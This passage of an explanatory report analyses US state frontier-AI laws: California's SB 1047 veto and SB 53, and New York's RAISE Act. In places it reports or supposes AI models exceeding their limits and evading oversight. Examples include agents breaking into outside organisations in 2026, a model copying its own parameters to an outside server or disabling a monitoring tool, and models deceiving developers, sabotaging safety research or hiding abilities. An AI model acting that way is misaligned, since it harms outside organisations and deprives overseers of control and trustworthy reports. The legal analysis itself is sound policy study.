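Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the bill prohibited release and use. A company could therefore break the law with a model it used only internally, for example to write its own software. Wiener later claimed that SB 1047 would have covered the 2026 incidents in which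 AI agents broke into outside organisations.

From January 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. The bill would also have required developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Theft of a model's parameters or autonomous behaviour that no user had requested would have counted as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if it caused no damage. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

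The bill would have let the attorney general sue for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of compute, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. These penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, or property loss or damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The bill put no such condition on injunctions, so the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a dangerous release before anyone was hurt.

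### Supporters and opponents

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The June list of supporters included AI safety organisations, some small AI companies and the state council of the service workers' union SEIU. The opponents were mostly trade associations, led by the California Chamber of Commerce. They ranged from the technology groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress to the California Land Title Association.

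The Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk uses, and that its vague requirements would make developers liable for failing to foresee what other people did with their models. Chamber of Progress thought the bill would entrench the largest companies. The committee replied that the bill's requirements were "not onerous" and that the $100 million condition spared startups.

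Legislators fixed some of the problems. An early draft exempted models without dangerous capabilities, but developers had to show this before training, when there was no model to test. The Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, and the committee removed the exemption. Developers of open models worried that they would have to be able to shut down copies on other people's computers, so the committee limited the shutdown requirement to copies that the developer controlled. The June version required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, but the final bill required only a signed statement.

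The fine-tuning rule remained a problem. Under the bill, the original developer would have remained responsible for a model that someone else had altered, unless they had spent millions of dollars on computing. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety on those terms. It cited OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, and a leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens for the training of OpenAI's GPT-4. The fine-tuning figure is about one 65-millionth of the training figure.

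Critics also said that the bill regulated speculative harm. The committee described the bill's target as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", since the largest models of the time had used about a tenth of the computing power set as the threshold. The committee answered the critics by quoting the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which warned that a government that waited for "concrete harms" would almost certainly act too late. Wiener added that over the previous decade California had already seen the results of letting new technology grow unchecked.

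The critics were right about the models of mid-2024, but Grok-3, the first model above the threshold, came out less than five months after the veto. If the legislature had waited for such a model before it began drafting, the first safety protocols would have come well after the model's release.

Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that codified commitments large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, summed up most of its requirements as having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That summary is fair to the safety protocol but leaves out the duty of reasonable care. A company that already tests its models risks little by publishing its methods, but the duty adds the much greater risk that a court could find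 those tests inadequate.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly to the bill's size threshold, arguing that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also criticised the bill because it did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of where AI was heading.

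Small models can be dangerous. In 2022, researchers altered an AI system for designing drugs so that it rewarded toxicity, and within six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). SB 1047 would not have covered that system. This gap is a reason to write another rule for specialised models, but it does not make the largest general-purpose models any safer.

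The threshold had a more serious flaw. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, noted that developers needed less and less compute to reach a given level of performance. A dangerous ability that first appears in models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP will later appear in models trained with less. The European Commission can designate an individual smaller model as a systemic risk, but California's agency could only have lowered the compute threshold for all models. Even then, the $100 million condition would have exempted models that cost less to train.

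Newsom's complaint about high-risk settings is weaker. It resembles the French, German and Italian argument that the law should regulate uses, and it has the same problem. It also conflicts with the first objection, that the bill covered too few systems. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which used the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

Newsom's demand for empirical evidence did not require waiting until people were harmed. Bommasani and colleagues point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict the harm it would do. Evidence of risk grew quickly after the veto. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A month later, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Both companies had tested their models and published the results voluntarily. SB 1047 would have made testing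 compulsory for covered models, so the veto delayed a source of the evidence Newsom wanted.

Still, some rules need more evidence than others. A duty to publish test results does little harm if the danger turns out to be small, but a ban on unreasonable risk requires someone to decide which risks are reasonable, and Bommasani and colleagues called the available tests "nascent and ad hoc". A court might have resorted to comparing a developer with its competitors, which would have set a low standard if they were all careless. Newsom could have cited this problem to ask for a narrower bill, but it did not justify leaving California without a frontier AI law for another year.

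The California Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom for the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation. Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) called the bill the country's most promising opportunity for responsible guardrails.

### "Trust but verify"

In September 2024, Newsom asked three scholars to lead a working group on frontier AI: the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and released its final report on 17 June. The report endorsed no particular bill, and the Office of the Governor of California (2025) presented it as a framework for policymakers in other states too.

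Bommasani and colleagues based their recommendations on the principle of "trust but verify". Under this principle, the state should use developers' expertise because they know the most about their models, but outsiders must be able to check what developers say. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that companies disclose their safety practices and tests, that the law protect whistleblowers and independent researchers, and that developers report harmful incidents to the government. Companies had been voluntarily disclosing little about their safety practices and tests. In a 2024 index of 14 major developers, the average score for openness about how they reduced risks was 31%.

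The report supported early disclosure with three histories.

The internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community. Researchers were warning about weak computer security by the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself uncontrollably and compromised 5–10% of those machines within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained, and by the time the internet was a commercial network they were very hard to remove.

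Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous". Weak federal regulation also overrode stronger action by the states. Lawsuits exposed the companies' internal evidence and ended in a 1998 settlement worth an estimated $200–240 billion over its first 25 years.

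In 1968 a study for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. Later, ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues argue that independent assessment would have given governments this evidence when they could still act cheaply.

The tobacco and energy cases are better evidence for verification than for disclosure. Much of the research on smoking was already public in the 1950s, yet companies still created doubt about it. The report concedes that transparency alone is not enough. Some respondents objected that AI companies are more open than tobacco and oil companies were, since they publish safety reports and invite outside testing. The report agrees that AI companies' motives may differ, but voluntary openness can end when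 it becomes expensive.

The internet case is most like frontier AI, because the danger lay in a design that became harder to change as more people relied on it. But all three cases are histories of delay, so they show the harm caused by waiting and don't show whether an early rule would have worked.

### From the report to SB 53

Wiener already had another bill, SB 53, before the legislature. It proposed protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and plans for a public computing cluster, both ideas from SB 1047. On 9 July 2025, three weeks after the final report, Wiener announced amendments that turned it into a transparency bill (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The Assembly committee then proposed further changes, which the table marks with an asterisk.

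| Subject | SB 1047 | Working group | SB 53 in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | Publish and follow one that meets a duty of reasonable care | Disclose safety practices | Publish and follow one, with no set standard |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Disclose risks and test results | Explain any decision to release one |
| Shutdown | Must be able to shut the model down | No specific proposal | Disclose whether this is possible* |
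| Outside checks | Yearly audits from 2026 | Independent evaluation | Yearly audits from 2030* |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Required from developers, optional for users | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat* |
| Threshold | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in compute costs | Not compute alone; easy to revise | 10^26 FLOP, plus $100 million in annual revenue* |

The report clearly influenced SB 53's disclosure duties. The committee cited the tobacco case to explain why developers should publish a report with each new model. SB 53 also required them to publish their assessments of risks from internal use, a subject on which Bommasani and colleagues had urged oversight.

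The threshold followed the report less closely. Bommasani and colleagues had warned against using ordinary business measures to decide which companies to regulate, because a small company such as China's DeepSeek can build a powerful model. The committee still proposed a revenue condition to spare startups.

SB 53 dropped SB 1047's duty of reasonable care and its ban on releasing dangerous models. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group nevertheless opposed it, but the Chamber of Commerce, which had opposed SB 1047 outright, opposed SB 53 only "unless amended".

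## California's SB 53

Legislators narrowed SB 53 again in early September 2025 to meet opponents' objections. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect in January 2026. The law, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to describe their precautions, and the largest developers must also follow the precautions they describe. Developers must report certain serious incidents to the state.

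### Frontier developers and large frontier developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places duties on two groups of developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. A large frontier developer also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of its affiliates. An AI laboratory with few sales of its own therefore counts as large if a company with enough revenue controls it, but an independent start-up with almost no sales does not, even if it has raised billions from investors.

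The compute count is cumulative. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and later adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good answers, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP makes it a frontier model. The Act is less clear about companies that fine-tune someone else's model. Its definition of a developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used", which suggests that a company does not take on the duties by making a small adjustment to another company's frontier model. SB 1047 would have set a numerical threshold for such cases.

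| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one |
| Report with each new model | Basic facts, such as intended uses | Also summarise risk assessments and their results |
| Risk from internal use | No duty | Send summaries to the state, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Same |
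| False statements | None about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | Also none about following the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation, and clear notice of rights | Also provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A smaller frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, but SB 53 sets no fine if it doesn't. Employees can sue developers of either size to enforce the whistleblower rules.

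### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of SB 53's duties depend on its definition of catastrophic risk. Safety frameworks and summaries of risk from internal use have to cover only catastrophic risk.

The risk must be "foreseeable and material", so a company can ignore far-fetched scenarios. It can arise from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, which includes a model that the company never releases. The model must "materially contribute" to the harm but does not have to be its only cause.

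The rest of the definition limits which harms count. A single incident must meet the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If criminals used a model to commit a thousand separate frauds that cost $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. The clause on cyberattacks and serious crimes also applies only when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight". It would not cover an attack on a power grid by a model that a gang closely supervised, however much damage the attack did.

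The Act's definition excludes harm from information that the public can find in a substantially similar form elsewhere. The other source can't be a general-purpose AI model, so a company can't excuse itself by pointing to a competitor's chatbot that gives the same answer. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

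### Safety frameworks and transparency reports

A large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. These include how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the parameters of unreleased models from theft. The framework must also cover risks from models the company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

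SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach to each subject but does not require any particular approach. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the amended bill, says developers must state "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer could apparently satisfy the clause on outside assessors by writing that it rarely uses them.

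A company must keep the promises in its published framework, but it can change them. It must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification. The Act does not require it to publish the change before acting on it. A company that found its new model too dangerous under its own rules could therefore relax the rules, release the model and publish its justification up to 30 days later. It would at least have to justify the change publicly, which it might find embarrassing.

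Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need only give the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, any restrictions, the company's website and a way to contact it. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. They can put all this in a system card, the technical report that many of them already publish with each model.

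Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. A company that keeps a model for its own staff therefore does not have to publish a transparency report, however long they use it.

Companies can redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no clause letting the attorney general demand the unredacted version, though the five-year rule preserves it in case an investigator needs it.

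### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets "another reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing.

This duty goes further than a transparency report because it covers unreleased models. A company may use such a model to write its software or train its next model, and a flaw could do damage long before release. But the office receives only a summary of the company's own assessment, and the Act gives it no power to test the model. The summaries are also exempt from California's public records law, so outside researchers can't check them.

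### Critical safety incidents

Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. *Senate Bill No. 53* lists four kinds of incident.

- **Theft of or tampering with a model's parameters.** The Act covers unauthorised access to the "model weights", meaning the parameters, as well as changes to them and their removal. But the incident counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service steals a frontier model and nobody gets hurt, the company has no duty to report the theft.
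- **"Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk."** The natural reading is that the harm must be on the scale of the definition. This is the only kind for which property damage alone could be enough.
- **Loss of control of a model, "causing death or bodily injury".** A model that escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers does not meet this definition if it injures nobody. The break-ins of July 2026 exposed this limit.
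- **Deception of the developer.** A model uses "deceptive techniques" to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and it does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

Only the fourth kind of incident can give an early warning, because it requires neither injury nor damage. Its conditions leave much to the company's judgement. An engineer who finds that a model has disabled a monitoring tool must decide whether the model was being deceptive or just made a mistake, and whether the episode made a catastrophe materially more likely. The exception for tests covers only those designed to provoke deception, so a model that deceives its developer during a test of its coding ability could still trigger the duty to report.

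The deadline falls to 24 hours if a critical safety incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", and the developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. But the shorter deadline applies only to something that already qualifies as a critical safety incident. If terrorists steal a model's parameters and are about to use them in an attack, the theft does not meet the first definition until it has led to an injury, even though lives are in imminent danger. The 24-hour deadline therefore applies to theft and loss of control only after someone has been hurt.

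Signatories of the EU's code, by contrast, must report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt.

The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers. It can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the public can't obtain them. The public can also report incidents, though the office doesn't have to review those reports. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* points out that these rules suddenly made an emergency agency an important governing body for frontier AI. The office can also accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of its own.

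### False statements and whistleblowers

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

These bans matter because much of the law relies on what companies write about themselves. Often only an insider can tell that a report is wrong, so SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers.

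The Act protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not prevent them from reporting, or punish them for reporting, a violation of the Act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe the violation or danger exists. The employee must also report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, and the Act does not list journalists among these recipients.

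The whistleblower protection is strong in some respects. If an employee sues and shows that whistleblowing probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can block the retaliation while the case continues, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Officers and directors do not receive reports in which they are accused.

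Few people qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protections. According to the Assembly committee, the amendments removed contractors, whom AI companies may hire to test models. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late changes narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who builds training software and discovers a danger by chance may not be covered, because assessing such dangers is someone else's job.

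"Illusion" is still too strong, because existing California law lets any employee report a violation of a statute, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right. The gap is in cases where a model is dangerous but the company has broken no law, which is quite possible under SB 53 because it sets no safety standard for models.

### What the Act leaves out

SB 53 does not prohibit a company from releasing a dangerous model. It sets no minimum standard of safety and does not require developers to get permission before training or deploying a model. The Act's opening findings acknowledge that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but none of the Act's duties requires it.

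The Act also does not require an outside audit. A company has to describe how it uses outside assessors and disclose how far they were involved with each new model, but it can choose them and decide what they may see. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-recognised auditors and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors, but neither of these later California laws requires a developer to hire an auditor.

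Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. The smallest company that can be fined has $500 million in annual revenue, of which $1 million is 0.2%. The EU's maximum for a company of about that size is 3%. The Act does not specify whether a breach lasting months counts as one violation or many, so the total could be higher. Unlike SB 1047, it does not provide for a court order to stop a dangerous release.

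Critics and supporters largely agree on what the law does but disagree on whether it is a good place to begin. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored it against ten principles for governing AI and called it "foundational but limited". According to an explainer from Brookings, a think tank, much of the law codifies what the major companies already claimed to do. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

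That is a good argument against writing a list of tests into a statute, but a weaker one against having any standard at all. A duty of reasonable care, like the one in SB 1047, would have become stricter as testing improved, without a new law, although courts would have had to decide what was reasonable. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations in November 2026 for standards set by the state.

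Codifying existing practice has some value. A company that had only promised to follow its framework could drop the promise when a competitor got ahead. Under SB 53, it can still rewrite the framework, but it must do so publicly and can't lawfully ignore the version in force.

### What the final amendments changed

Legislators made many of these changes after the bill had passed the Assembly committee 10 to 0. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. The committee's September analysis likewise attributes the changes to "opposition concerns".

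| Subject | Earlier version | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Revenue of a large developer | More than $100 million | More than $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Critical safety incidents | Some categories did not require harm | Those categories require harm |
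| Whistleblowers | Included contractors | Employees only, with the rights above for those who handle critical risks |
| Updating who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |

Removing the audits weakened the law's "trust but verify" design the most. The final Act kept the reports but dropped the only check that every large developer would have had to accept. The reduced penalty matters less, because even $10 million would have been small for the largest developers.

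The change to the attorney general's role may matter more over time. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that, before this change, the bill would have let the attorney general amend the definitions directly. The Department of Technology can only make yearly recommendations, so if a dangerous ability appears in models below 10^26 FLOP, the legislature will have to pass another bill to cover them.

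At least one revision made the law broader. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final casualty threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

Anthropic supported the amended bill. OpenAI lobbied against it, but in August 2026, after its models had broken into another company's systems, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

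### The first complaint under the Act

The first public dispute over compliance came about five weeks after the Act took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI said in the system card that it was treating the model as "High" capability in cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that rating. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The card also rated the model "High" for biology but not for AI self-improvement.

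SB 53 is meant to produce disclosures like this one, which gave outsiders something to check. When a model has a high cybersecurity rating, OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, calls for safeguards meant to stop it from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

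OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when a high cybersecurity rating came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed the model lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the report released with the model.

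The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading could be correct, but the timing of its clarification is a problem. If the condition about autonomy was new, it was probably a material change, and OpenAI had to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days. It had no such duty if the condition was there all along. A court would have to decide whether the condition was new from the text OpenAI wrote. The Act provides a good-faith defence to the charge of misleading the public, but not to the charge of failing to follow a framework.

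The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment, this time for models it used internally on a large scale. The attorney general sued OpenAI in November, but over the break-ins of 2026 (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

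The case also suggests that companies will learn to write vague promises if the state punishes only precise ones. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of a breach only because the framework tied a particular safeguard to a particular rating. A company that promised only "appropriate measures" would be much harder to catch. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said the Act requires little more from a company than "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about following it.

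### How implementation stood in late 2026

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list choices that California still had to make as it began implementing SB 53, including how much detail a framework needs, which companies to cover and how to sort information about incidents. They expect these choices to shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

They endorse the law's basic approach but say California needs to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research. The first two needs follow from the text of the Act. The state can compare a company's reports with the company's framework, but SB 53 gives it no right to run its own tests, and a company can lawfully stay silent about a serious event that injured nobody.

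Two members of the group that assessed the policy, Singer and Cuéllar, had worked on the 2025 report that proposed "trust but verify". By the time the study appeared, Cuéllar had moved to Anthropic and another member to the Office of Emergency Services. The group's members know the law well, but when they call it a critical first step, they are partly judging their own work. Moses, an outsider looking for ways to strengthen state law, is harsher, arguing that companies' reports consistently underestimate threats and omit important information, including about models going rogue.

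From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the governor and legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must send one on whistleblowers' reports. Both will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. The first incident report could be very short even if 2026 was a dangerous year, because there are few frontier developers and the definition of an incident excludes most events without injuries.

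## New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill in June 2025, more than three months before California enacted SB 53. The bill was much stricter than SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only if legislators replaced most of it with California's text. Illinois adopted much the same text in July 2026 and added a yearly independent audit, which California's legislators had dropped.

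### Three texts of the RAISE Act

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). Bores originally wanted to require AI companies to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, and disclose major security incidents, and to bar them from firing employees who flag risks. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), legislators removed the outside review and the employee protections before the final vote. Bores's office said New York's labour law already covered most or all of the conduct in the employee section.

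Both houses passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025. Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December in exchange for legislators' promise to change it through a separate bill, known in New York as a chapter amendment. Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The June bill and the December act have the same wording, that of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). The amendment, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced that wording.

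| Subject | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in compute costs, or a smaller model distilled from one for more than $5 million | More than 10^26 FLOP |
| Companies with the fullest duties | More than $100 million spent on compute for frontier models | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
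| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court order to stop a violation | Available | Not mentioned |
| Start date | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

The 90 days ran out about a week before Hochul signed the amendment, so New York briefly had, on paper, the strictest frontier AI law in the United States.

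### What the amendment removed and added

The most important provision the amendments removed was the ban on deploying a dangerous model. The December act prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it required appropriate safeguards against that risk. As in SB 1047, the ban covered a company's own use of a model, except for training, development and testing. Under the amended act, a large developer must summarise its risk assessment when it releases a model, but it can release the model whatever the assessment found, as long as its own safety framework allows it.

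The amended act keeps the 72-hour deadline but applies it to far fewer events. The December act covered the theft or escape of a model's parameters, the critical failure of safety controls, unauthorised use, and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. These events counted even if nobody was hurt, as long as they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended act uses California's definition, under which theft and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury.

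Suppose a model copies its own parameters to an outside server, and the company deletes the copy before it does any damage. Under the December act, the company would have had 72 hours to report the incident. Under the amended act, it must report the incident only if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, noted that industry had won wording that made only the more egregious acts reportable.

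The revenue test also exempts some companies from the main duties. A start-up that has spent $300 million on training but earns $20 million a year would have counted as a large developer in December. It now doesn't need a safety framework, and the attorney general can't fine it for failing to report an incident. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) points out that the earlier test would also have covered Chinese developers, which tend to have lower revenue.

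The rule on distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, was also removed. A distilled model can have similar abilities at a small fraction of the cost, so a law with a threshold based only on training compute may miss it.

The amendment also strengthened parts of the act. It removed the $100 million cost condition, so a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP stays covered as computing gets cheaper. It also lowered the casualty threshold and extended some duties to smaller frontier developers. Large developers now have to publish a report with each new model and send summaries of risks from internal use to the state, neither of which the December act required.

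### Why Hochul insisted on changes

Hochul wrote in her approval message that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Some of the bill was vague, since it did not explain what made a risk unreasonable or a safeguard appropriate. Developers would have had to guess what a court would accept.

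But legislators could have kept the ban and listed what a court should consider, as SB 1047 did. Vagueness also doesn't explain why the maximum fines fell by 90%, since legislators can attach a large fine to a precise duty just as easily.

Industry pressure better explains those changes. WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that lobbyists had pushed Hochul to remove the release ban. According to City & State, she opened negotiations with a near copy of SB 53, and she reportedly threatened to veto the bill if legislators refused it. The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline, higher fines for repeat violations and a dedicated oversight office.

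Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the result because following California's law would reduce "patchwork policy" for companies that operate in several states. This is a good reason to use the same definitions and forms, but a weaker reason to remove the ban, because a company can hold back a dangerous model in New York without breaking California's law.

The sponsors presented the deal as a victory. Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said it proved that SB 53 was not the ceiling on AI safety. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), they said that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to kill or weaken the bill. The RAISE Act is stronger than California's law on the speed of reporting and the powers of the new office, but weaker on whistleblowers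 because it has no section on them.

### What New York adds to California's model

The RAISE Act requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. California allows 15 days from discovery. Because reasonable belief is enough to start the 72 hours, a company can't postpone its report by prolonging its own investigation.

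**Registration and ownership.** A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the oversight costs. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has owned that much in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must name only owners of at least 50%. Each company must also name three contacts for officials and renew the statement every two years or when the information changes materially.

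The act requires companies to register but, unlike a licensing law, gives the state no power to refuse them on safety grounds. The state can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file, or about $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. Still, officials will know who controls each developer and whom to call in an emergency.

Large developers pay the full cost of administering the RAISE Act in proportional shares, though the act doesn't specify whether the shares depend on revenue, the number of models or something else. The office that administers the act therefore doesn't have to compete with schools and hospitals for state funding.

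The RAISE Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's financial companies. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department as a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. The office can adopt any rules it needs to implement the act. The California agency that receives reports has no such general power.

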